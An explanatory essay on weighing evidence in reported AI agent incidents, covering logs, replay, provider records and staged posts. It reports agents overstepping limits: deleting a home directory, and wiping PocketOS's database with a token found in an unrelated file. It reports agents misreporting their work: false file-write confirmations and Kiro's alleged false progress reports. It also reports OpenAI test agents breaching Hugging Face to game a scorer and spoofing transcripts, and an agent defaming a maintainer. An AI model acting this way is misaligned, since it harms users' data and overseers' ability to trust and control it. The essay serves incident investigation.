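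Without any of these, people have to reconstruct the earlier state from other traces. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, the package manager Nix and session logs. Session logs can help because their tool calls and results may contain the text of files the agent read or wrote. They cover only the files the agent handled, but they can show what a file contained shortly before it was deleted.

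### Replaying commands and resampling the model

Rerunning the user's prompt is a weak test even on an unchanged product, because a language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones. If an agent issues a destructive command in 2% of runs, the chance that ten reruns all avoid it is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A reader would need 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A single clean run is very weak evidence against the user's account, because its probability is 98% if the account is true and about 100% if it is false.

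Those figures assume that the model and its surroundings have stayed the same, which may not be true even within one session. Guillemot had asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up after his agents, and the model started reviewing its own code. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's software then flagged the work as risky and switched the session to Opus 5 and later to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The script passed, but the clean-up after the test reused the variable that held the home directory's location and deleted the directory. Someone who gave Guillemot's first prompt to Fable might never trigger the switch, and would then be testing Fable instead of Opus 4.8 at the step where the deletion happened.

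The agent's surroundings also change, partly because of the incident itself. Rebuilding a test environment is harmless if the 614 junctions no longer exist. Gupta's prompt would probably do no damage on a computer where the agent could create the folder.

Two more careful procedures separate questions that a rerun mixes together. One is replay, which means running the recorded commands again, without the model, on a restored copy of the files to see whether they cause the same damage. Because replay involves no sampling, one run is often enough if the operating system, shell and starting files match the originals. Replay suits cases where the fault is in a script's text. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove cache folders, which then emptied his F: drive. According to his post,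 a misused backslash had reduced the folder's path to `\`, which Windows reads as the root of the current drive. Anyone with the script could check this on an empty virtual machine. The junction explanation would be just as easy to check if the developer published the clean-up script.

A successful replay shows that the commands could have done the damage, but not that an agent issued them, because a person typing the same commands would have got the same result.

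Resampling means giving the model its recorded input from just before the decisive step many times and counting how often it issues the harmful command. This measures how prone the model is to the mistake in that situation. According to Ezell and colleagues, a faithful attempt requires the complete input, the same model version and runtime environment, and the same settings. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of those choices. An outsider rarely has all of this. The system prompt may be missing from the log, or the provider may have withdrawn the model.

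Resampling several steps in a row is harder than resampling one, because the log contains results only for the commands the agent originally issued. Once the model chooses a different command, the investigator needs a working copy of the original environment to run it in.

If an investigator can meet these conditions, resampling can test a cause as well as a tendency. For Gupta's files, the investigator could prepare two versions of the input from just before the first move command, one with a clear message that the folder could not be created and one with no output from the command to create it. If the model stopped after the clear message and went on without it, the likely cause would be that no usable error had reached the model. If it moved the files in both versions, better error messages would not have saved them. The same method could test Tom's Hardware's suggestion that the switch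 to Opus 4.8 contributed to Guillemot's loss. The investigator would give both models the input from just before the faulty test and compare how often each reused the variable.

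## Records held by other parties

Most of the evidence discussed so far comes from the user's computer, where the user and often the agent can edit it. When an agent sends a request to another company's system, that company may keep its own record, which normally neither the user nor the agent can change.

One such record can be stronger evidence than many more pages of the poster's log. A cloud host's record, for example, is one that a forger can't write to. Suppose a skilled forger keeps 98% of her pages free of contradictions, while genuine pages never contain any. Ten more clean pages then multiply the odds that the log is genuine by 1/0.98^10, or about 1.2. If the host has a matching record of the deletion in 90% of true cases and 5% of false ones, finding that record multiplies the odds by 18. These figures are only illustrative.

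The 5% covers the possibility that the poster deleted the data herself. The host writes the record, but anyone with the right password can trigger it, so the record is better evidence that someone deleted the data than that an agent did.

### Who records what

The model provider has the closest thing to a second copy of the trajectory. If another company built the agent, that company may be the provider's customer, and a person who lost data in the incident may have no right to request the records. An employer can also have a copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a Compliance API for organisations, which stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on users' machines for six years by default. If an employee edited her local log months later, the employer's copy would presumably not change.

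A cloud host typically records when a request arrived, which credential it used and what it changed. The account's owner can often see part of this record in an activity log, and the host's staff can see more. The record does not include the conversation that led to the request.

A code host such as GitHub keeps the commits that users upload. The dates inside a commit come from the user's computer, and the user can set them to anything, so the time the host received the upload is better evidence. Anyone can read the commits of a public project, so they are one of the few outside records a reader can get without asking.

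Payment and email services rarely record anything about an agent, but their records can show what the lost data contained. After the PocketOS deletion, discussed below, the company's founder rebuilt customers' bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe still listed and billed some recent customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Only the account holder or the service can retrieve most of these records, but people who received a confirmation email have a copy.

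A model-routing service passes an agent's requests to models from many companies, so its records can show which model answered. Balaghi Eynalou, a researcher at the University of Genoa, used such a record to correct his own report on a security agent running in OpenClaw. The agent had falsely confirmed writing a file to the host computer, and he first blamed a large NVIDIA model. The activity log of the routing service OpenRouter showed that a much smaller NVIDIA model had produced the message. Nine models from five providers had served 143 requests over about 21 hours without the operator's knowledge.

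OpenRouter stores information about each request by default, such as token counts and response times. It normally stores the text of prompts and responses only if the user opts in. According to OpenRouter, users can't have the activity log deleted, so a poster can't remove an inconvenient entry. But Balaghi Eynalou worked from a spreadsheet file of the log, and anyone can edit such a file. An outsider could rely on the entries only if OpenRouter confirmed them or showed them directly. A similar service from the internet company Cloudflare can store more, including the prompt and the response, according to Cloudflare's *Logging*.

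### PocketOS and its cloud host

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Its founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer on X), blamed the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. This required an API token, a password that one program uses to send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single `volumeDelete` request then removed the production data and the volume's backups in nine seconds.

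Crane published the command, with the token blanked out, and the agent's confession. Futurism warned that his account "heavily relies on the AI's self-diagnosis". As explained earlier, a confession is weak evidence. The command was more useful because Railway could search its own records for it.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's account of the deletion but differs on much of the rest.

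| Point | Crane's post | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | One `volumeDelete` request removed the volume | Confirmed, with the same command |
| Token | Made for managing web domains; every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful | It had account-wide access, the broadest of four levels |
| Endpoint (the address that received the request) | No confirmation step | Confirmed: deletion was immediate, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
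| Backups | Gone with the volume | They looked unavailable, but Railway also had off-site "disaster backups" |
| Recovery | Only a three-month-old backup; no answer from Railway after 30 hours | All data recovered |

The data recovery is the best-supported part of the story because both sides of the dispute reported it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 post, in which he wrote that Railway's chief executive had messaged him to say the company had recovered the data. The article describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Crane had spent the weekend attacking Railway and had contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to credit the company with a recovery that hadn't happened.

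Both sides can be partly right about the token. Railway offered tokens for one workspace or one project, which contradicts the description "effectively root", but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. Crane's other complaint, that he couldn't make a token only for managing domains, is therefore still valid unless the fourth level (a login system for third-party apps, with finer permissions) would have served his purpose.

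Abdelwahab writes that deletion through the API was immediate "until this week", but elsewhere in the same post he calls the endpoint "legacy", which makes the behaviour sound like a forgotten leftover. Crane also quotes an early reply from Jake Cooper, Railway's founder and chief executive: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Railway later said that anyone with a suitable token could do it, so an executive's first reaction is poor evidence of what the company's records contain.

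The company's confirmation also seems to go beyond what Railway could check itself. Railway could see the request, the token's level of access and the state of the backups on its own servers. But Abdelwahab writes that an agent sent the request, that it found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's servers would not normally show any of this, because its API treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automated script. Abdelwahab cites no source for these points and may be repeating Crane's account, in which case they add no support to it.

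Railway also had a commercial interest. Its post moves from the incident to the company's own agent and connection service, which it presents as safer. Its admissions that deletion was immediate and that the token process was confusing embarrassed the company, so they deserve more trust than its remarks about what AI agents are like. Railway published neither the log entry nor a time for the request, so readers have only its statement about the log.

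The recovery doesn't show that Railway can undo other deletions. A user who had deleted tables inside a database asked for the same help in a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply called the incidents "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own API.

### What the agent had been told to do

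Press reports disagree on a point that matters for deciding who was at fault. *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, by Raj, closely follows Crane's post. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different account, also attributed to Crane.

| Question | Crane's post | Business Today | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | A routine task in staging | "Routine infrastructure optimisation" | The user's messages, in the session log or at the model provider |
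| Had anyone asked for a removal? | No | Yes, a command to "clean up unused resources", which the agent misread | The same messages |
| Where did the token come from? | The agent found it in an unrelated file | PocketOS had given the agent access with an API key | The tool calls before the deletion |

If someone did ask the agent to clean up unused resources, it misread an instruction, and the line in its confession that "you never asked me to delete anything" is false or at least misleading. Crane's post mentions no such instruction. Business Today may have taken it from something else he wrote, or may have made a mistake.

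Incident databases don't resolve the disagreement. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent acted "after misinterpreting a routine task", which fits either version. The AI Incident Database describes a staging task and a broadly scoped token, and uses the word "reportedly".

Railway also can't tell whether the agent found the token or received it, because a valid token looks the same on its servers in both cases. The evidence would have to come from PocketOS's computer, from Cursor or from Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the incident from either company. PocketOS could have published the session log, which could be edited but would at least contain the original task. A lawsuit could have required the companies to preserve and disclose their copies.

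### Investigators inside the company

OpenAI gave outsiders far more access after an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes this access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and one person from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

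These records contained information that Hugging Face's server logs did not. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The intrusion alone might have suggested that they were trying to get the answers.

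METR also checked the two collections against each other. It drew a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Gaps in individual transcripts explain the difference. A reader of a posted log usually can't do this check, because there is no second collection to sample from.

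On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier ones, that it chose by searching simply for use of the board. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a recurring word they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

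Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, provided one check from outside OpenAI. It reported cutting off access to its systems on July 13, and METR's transcripts also show the agents losing access then. The match is small, but it connects the two companies' records.

METR states the limits of its work at length:

- OpenAI set the period and agreed the seven questions in advance. The investigation excluded safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and events after July 13.
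- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR writes that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to the conclusions.
- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.
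- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed them and tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

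A company's record is independent of an agent only if the agent can't write to the place where the company keeps it. The agents had spoofed parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though all the cases it found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but it says that by July 19 agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out.

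METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected its judgement in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal power to demand the records would have less reason to worry about this.

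### How long the records last

Most model providers delete their records within weeks unless a customer, an investigation or a law requires otherwise.

| Holder | Record | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial API | Inputs and outputs | Deleted within 30 days |
| OpenAI, API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Google, Gemini API | Logs of prompts and responses | Up to 55 days; the developer can choose 7, 14, 28 or 55 |
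| OpenRouter | Prompts and responses, if the user opts in | At least 3 months, unless the account owner requests deletion |

The retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI's developer documentation, Google's *Data logging and sharing* and OpenRouter's *Input & Output Logging*. Google also lets developers save selected logs in a dataset with no set expiry, and doing so would be a sensible first step after an incident.

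If Cursor's use of Claude fell under Anthropic's standard terms, Anthropic would have deleted its copy of the PocketOS conversation by about May 24, 2026, unless an exception applied. By June, Anthropic would have had no copy to check Crane's story against.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, so the provider normally doesn't store their prompts or responses. Anthropic makes exceptions to meet legal duties and combat misuse, and it still keeps the results of its automatic safety checks. Those results might show that a request looked suspicious, but they can't replace a record of the command, and an accidental deletion may not look like misuse.

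In 2026 Anthropic began requiring data from its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days, and said that zero retention was not available to organisations with access to them. According to Anthropic's *Covered models*, its policies for these models also apply on other companies' cloud platforms. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, by contrast, was testing a system that would detect misuse and send the company only a narrow safety signal. Two weeks later, Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was backing away from its requirement after businesses complained. The replacement would eventually offer the same privacy as zero retention.

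Businesses have good reasons to want providers not to keep records of their sessions, since prompts can contain trade secrets and customers' data. Without those records, the provider may be unable to confirm or contradict a company's account when an agent damages its systems.

The European Union's AI Act will require some records to be kept longer. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the companies that supply and use those systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Amendments have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside both groups.

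*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) criticised these provisions, drawing on comments from 23 experts. The articles don't name specific fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's stored memory or work that one agent passes to another. Six months may also be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory and nobody notices until much later. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that companies may choose to log more than the law requires, for their own security. They also warn that detailed incident reports can leak private data, and that attackers may target the systems that collect them.

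## Staged incidents and human acts credited to agents

A posted record can support a false story even if every word of it is genuine. The poster may have asked for the behaviour in a message she left out. She may have run the agent a hundred times and published only the one alarming result. Or she may have written the agent's message herself and sent it from the agent's account.

Many of the best-known examples come from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. These agents typically run on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's judgment that even the posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy".

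### Behaviour that someone asked for

The Daily Dot reported that one X user posted screenshots showing how they had told their bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity" on Moltbook. Anyone who saw only the bot's post would have seen no sign of the request.

An owner can also put the request in a file. An OpenClaw agent reads its personality from a text file called `SOUL.md`, and 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that the owner therefore decides what the agent "believes", how it writes and which subjects it takes up. An owner could write "you resent humans" in this file and, weeks later, truthfully say that she had asked the agent for nothing that day.

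Hidden instructions can mislead readers even if nobody means to deceive them. Agents on Moltbook often wrote about "my human", one of the themes that drew attention to the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced this theme to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and carry it out step by step. They largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. The paper identified six changes to these instructions from 41 copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, so outsiders could recover part of what the agents had been told.

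A screenshot shows a request only if the poster includes it. A shared link to the whole conversation would show a request typed there, but might not show one written in a personality file. A full log should contain everything the user typed. It should also contain the file's text if the agent opened the file with a tool call, but may not if the software added the file to the model's input directly. The model provider's copy of the input is the best record, because any instruction the model followed must be in it. A cloud host would record only the action that followed.

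### Many runs and one post

If an agent does something alarming in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A user who spends an afternoon on 100 runs will therefore more likely than not get an alarming session, without a leading prompt or any editing.

The post misleads readers about how often the agent does this. In 100 attempts, an example would almost certainly appear if the agent did it in 10% of runs, and would have about a 63% chance of appearing if the agent did it in 1%. The post is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to appear at the higher rate, and a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can hardly tell the two rates apart.

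Readers can also select posts by choosing which ones to share. Li counted 226,938 posts on Moltbook in its first fourteen days. If one in 10,000 happened to read like a declaration of war on humanity, there would have been about 23 of them, and readers could have made any one of them go viral.

When a user makes near-identical requests in 100 sessions and publishes only one, more detail about that session does little to expose the staging. A screenshot, a shared link and a full log may all describe it accurately and contain nothing about the other 99. The logs of those sessions might still be on the user's disk if she hasn't deleted them. The provider's records could show all the requests coming from one account, and even a bill might show unusually heavy use.

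### A person using the agent's account

An agent posts on Moltbook by sending a web request with its API key, the password that identifies its account. A person can send the same request. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by a cloud security company, found that the site had no way to tell an AI from "a human with a script". Its database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents each. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could have registered a million agents in minutes. A Wired reporter posed as a bot with help from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*

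On January 31, two Moltbook accounts published more than 5,000 posts with the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans", 4,999 of them in a single minute. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. A screenshot of one such post would have looked like a hostile AI speaking for other AIs. In early February, Moltbook introduced a CAPTCHA meant to keep people out, but *When Agents Talk* notes that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model.

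Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, which exposed every agent's key and let anyone edit any post. Moltbook closed the last of these security holes at about 01:00 UTC on February 1. Before then, someone other than the agent or its owner could have written or edited any post, including those that readers could open on the real site.

Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication and found that two were linked to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps. The third was of "a post that doesn't exist". The owners of the two linked accounts had a marketing motive, but that doesn't establish whether they typed the posts, prompted them or only set up the agents. According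 to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart thought people had written the posts or at least directed them. The missing post may have been fabricated, or it may have been deleted.

A screenshot or a link to the post looks the same whoever wrote it. If the agent made the post, its session log should have a matching tool call containing the text the model produced. If the owner sent the request to Moltbook herself, the log would have no such call. If she dictated the text and told the agent to publish it, the log would have both the call and her message with the same words. Moltbook's server would receive the same valid key in all three cases, just as Railway could not tell whether an agent or a person was using its customer's token. The model provider could check whether its model had ever generated the text.

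### Telling people from agents by timing

Outsiders lack those private records for most Moltbook posts, so Li tried to separate people from agents using only post times. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a scheduler that wakes the agent at set intervals to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent woken only by its heartbeat would post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals less regular.

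The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. A value of 0 means the posts are evenly spaced. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between.

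Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes and checked how much each theme declined after a site shutdown at the start of February.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Decline after the shutdown | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
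| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes came from a clearly autonomous account, but that does not show that people started them. Li's abstract attributes four of the six to accounts with irregular timing, although the table and a version of the abstract quoted by Complex give only three. The case for the fourth, hostility to humans, rests on its decline, which Li takes as a sign that people had been keeping the theme alive. But a theme can fade within days on its own, and "my human" declined more than three of the themes attributed to people did. Li attributes that decline to a disruption of Moltbook's suggestions.

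The method's error rate is unknown because Li had no set of posts of known origin to test it on. The method also leaves out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts. A simple content check for promotional and similar wording showed no association with the timing classes. Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agents in again. In one passage, Li reports that human-operated accounts returned first, since 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, but in another, Li reports that the heartbeat-driven agents returned before the human operators. Even if the accounts with irregular timing did return first, that would mainly show which owners were paying attention, and an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts.

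Li's dates for the shutdown also conflict. Li puts its length at 44 hours, but the start and end Li gives are 68 hours apart. *When Agents Talk* lists posts from the evening of January 31, when the site was supposedly down. A start on February 1 would fit both the 44 hours and those posts.

Mistakes are also to be expected for a mathematical reason. According to Li, an agent decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If it checks the site at perfectly even intervals and posts at each check with probability p, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks therefore scores 0.71, in the ambiguous band, even though no person is involved. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

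An interruption can push an automated account's score above 1.0. With five gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours, the average gap is 10.7 hours and the standard deviation is 14.9 hours, which gives a score of 1.4. Unless the calculation leaves out the 44-hour gap, an agent that never missed a heartbeat would count as human-influenced because the site had been down.

Irregular timing also appears in other accounts that seem automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a similar measure, with comments included, to the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their 40 days of data. They rated 99 of them irregular, yet the median gap was under four minutes. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person typing. These accounts worked in bursts with pauses between them, as scripts often do. In *Behavioral Determinants of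 Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers ran the agents themselves. They scheduled a session every 20 minutes but restarted some by hand after server limits had stopped them, occasionally at a different frequency.

The times at which an agent posts are also ambiguous evidence of human involvement. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active agents it examined were all busier at some hours than others, and several posted mostly within two to six hours of the day. That could reflect a person's habits, or an agent running on a laptop that is only switched on in the evening.

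Timing can rule out that someone typed every post by hand, but it can't show whether anyone asked for the posts. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes timing as one way to detect AI systems acting on their own. It contrasts thousands of tasks in milliseconds with the pace of a person who waits for each result before giving the next order. But a person could have written the script or given a single order before the burst began.

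### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 (Willison, 2026), proposing a small code change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because, according to PC Gamer, the project had reserved that task for human contributors.

The account replied to Shambaugh with a link to a blog post about him. The post accused him of prejudice and of keeping AI agents out of open-source software, and speculated about his motives: "It's insecurity, plain and simple" (quoted in Cyber Magazine, 2026). Its author called itself MJ Rathbun and presented itself as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh wrote that an agent of unknown ownership had attacked him autonomously, but the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* lists the event, dated February 11, as something the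 agent "allegedly" did.

People disputed who had decided to attack Shambaugh, but not that the post and the pull request existed, since both were public. He weighed the evidence in a later post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the attack while pretending to be an AI.

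He points out that the pull request, the hostile post and a later apology all fell within one continuous 59-hour stretch of public activity. The account also published posts of about 1,000 words, with research and some invented facts, faster than a person could have written them by hand, and they read like AI-generated text. This is good evidence against a human author. But an operator who typed "write a post attacking him" at some point in those 59 hours would have left the same public trace, so the activity times do little to distinguish the 75% explanation from the 20% one.

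The other evidence for autonomy is weaker. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be unusual for a troll, and the operator had little reason to expect the post to go viral. The hostile post also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the agent closely. However, money is a possible motive for staging the incident, because someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story taking off, though Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists.

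The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator described sending short messages such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Between those two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission as written, though a "not" is probably missing. The operator didn't publish the messages themselves, which would settle the question.

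The operator released the agent's `SOUL.md`, which calls the agent a "scientific programming God". It tells the agent to have strong opinions, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and not to be an asshole. It contains no instruction to attack anyone and no text meant to disable a model's safety training. If the file is genuine, the personality it describes may therefore have been enough to produce the hostile post.

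It is harder to check whether the file is genuine. The agent's blog published a copy that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the second copy doesn't corroborate the first. Neither copy proves what the file contained on the day of the attack. The file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator couldn't say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. Shambaugh therefore leaves open whether the operator wrote a combative personality or the agent gradually developed one. A dated version history could have shown which happened.

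The only public logs of the agent's activity cover what it did on GitHub. The operator had rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. An investigator would have needed records from each company, and any that deletes its copies after 30 days would have lost them by mid-March. Shambaugh's 75% seems reasonable as a judgement, but much of the case for favouring that explanation over the 20% one depends on the word of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part.

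Press coverage didn't supply the missing evidence, and in one case it added false evidence. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained that Ars Technica had attributed quotations to him that he had never written. Ars Technica then admitted that AI had fabricated them.

### When a prompted result is still evidence

A prompted result still has value as evidence, and it becomes an experiment if the poster publishes the prompt. The X user's screenshots are evidence that a bot will announce a plan to overthrow humanity when its owner tells it to. They would be misleading only if someone cropped out that instruction.

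The `SOUL.md` from the matplotlib case can be tested in the same way. Anyone could give the file to an OpenClaw agent in a private copy of a project, reject the agent's code and count how often it writes something hostile about the person who rejected it. The test would show whether such a file is enough to produce the behaviour, even if the operator had invented the file afterwards, but it wouldn't establish what happened in February.

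Others need the complete input, the model's version and the settings to repeat such a demonstration, as they do for resampling. They also need the total number of runs, including those in which nothing notable happened, so that they can check a claim such as "three times in 300 runs".

Some conclusions don't depend on whether an agent acted on its own. 10a Labs classified 3,378 Moltbook posts as malicious, including some that tried to get other agents to install harmful software or hand over their keys. These posts are dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote them. Shambaugh similarly regards his own case as proof that personalised harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace, whoever ordered it. But showing that an agent retaliated without being told to requires the operator's messages and the agent's instructions as they stood on the day of the incident.

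## Hashes, signatures and redaction

The operator of the matplotlib agent could not show what `SOUL.md` had contained on the day of the attack. If the operator had given someone else a cryptographic hash of the file before that day, anyone could have checked the published copy against it. Hashes, signatures and timestamps can strengthen a posted record, but each proves less than posters tend to claim.

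### What each tool proves

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character value however long the file is. The same file always gives the same value, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value. A matching hash therefore shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash.

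To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute it from the file, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this content. Readers still need a reason to believe that the key belongs to the person or company named.

A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, though the file may be older. A timestamping service can receive the file's hash, add the time and sign both. Another method, OpenTimestamps, commits the hash to Bitcoin's public ledger. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) describes how anyone with validated Bitcoin data can then check the date without contacting the service that created the proof.

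A forger can hash, sign and redact an invented session, and every check will succeed, because the checks only test whether the published version has changed, not whether it was true to begin with.

### The Kiro transcript

The Kiro transcript is a 4,025-line file in which Amazon's coding assistant supposedly admits to weeks of false progress reports. It was meant to have a published hash, a signature and a timestamp. The Living Constitution's *Evidence provenance manifest* (2026), from the website that presents the case, sets out a sound procedure for checking them. A reader downloads the file, compares its SHA-256 hash with the published one, checks the author's signature and, optionally, checks an OpenTimestamps proof.

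The website doesn't provide enough to follow this procedure. The hash in the manifest's sample entry is missing its middle characters, and the manifest lists the key's fingerprint as a placeholder. In the preprint *Construct-Confidence Deception in Coding Assistants*, the transcript's author, Alejandro (2026), describes the file as published and identifiable by its hash. But *FOLIO 001*, The Living Constitution's page about the transcript, has instructions to request the file by email until it is published.

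The publication dates also conflict. The sample entry gives April 18, 2026, while The Living Constitution's *Responsible disclosure log* (2026) gives May 18. A genuine timestamp from April would at least show that the file existed by then.

According to the manifest, its checks don't prove that the events happened, and an author can sign a forged file as easily as a real one. For evidence of the events, it relies on Kiro's admission in the transcript and on the project's code repository. The admission is part of the record in question, so it can't corroborate that record. The repository is more useful because readers could look for the missing software themselves, though they would have to consider whether Alejandro had changed the repository. Alejandro was both the user in the case and the author of the preprint, and concedes that this is "a serious evidentiary weakness".

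Alejandro could publish the real hash without releasing the transcript. The file is far too long for anyone to guess its content from the hash, and two people who later received the transcript by email could confirm they had the same version.

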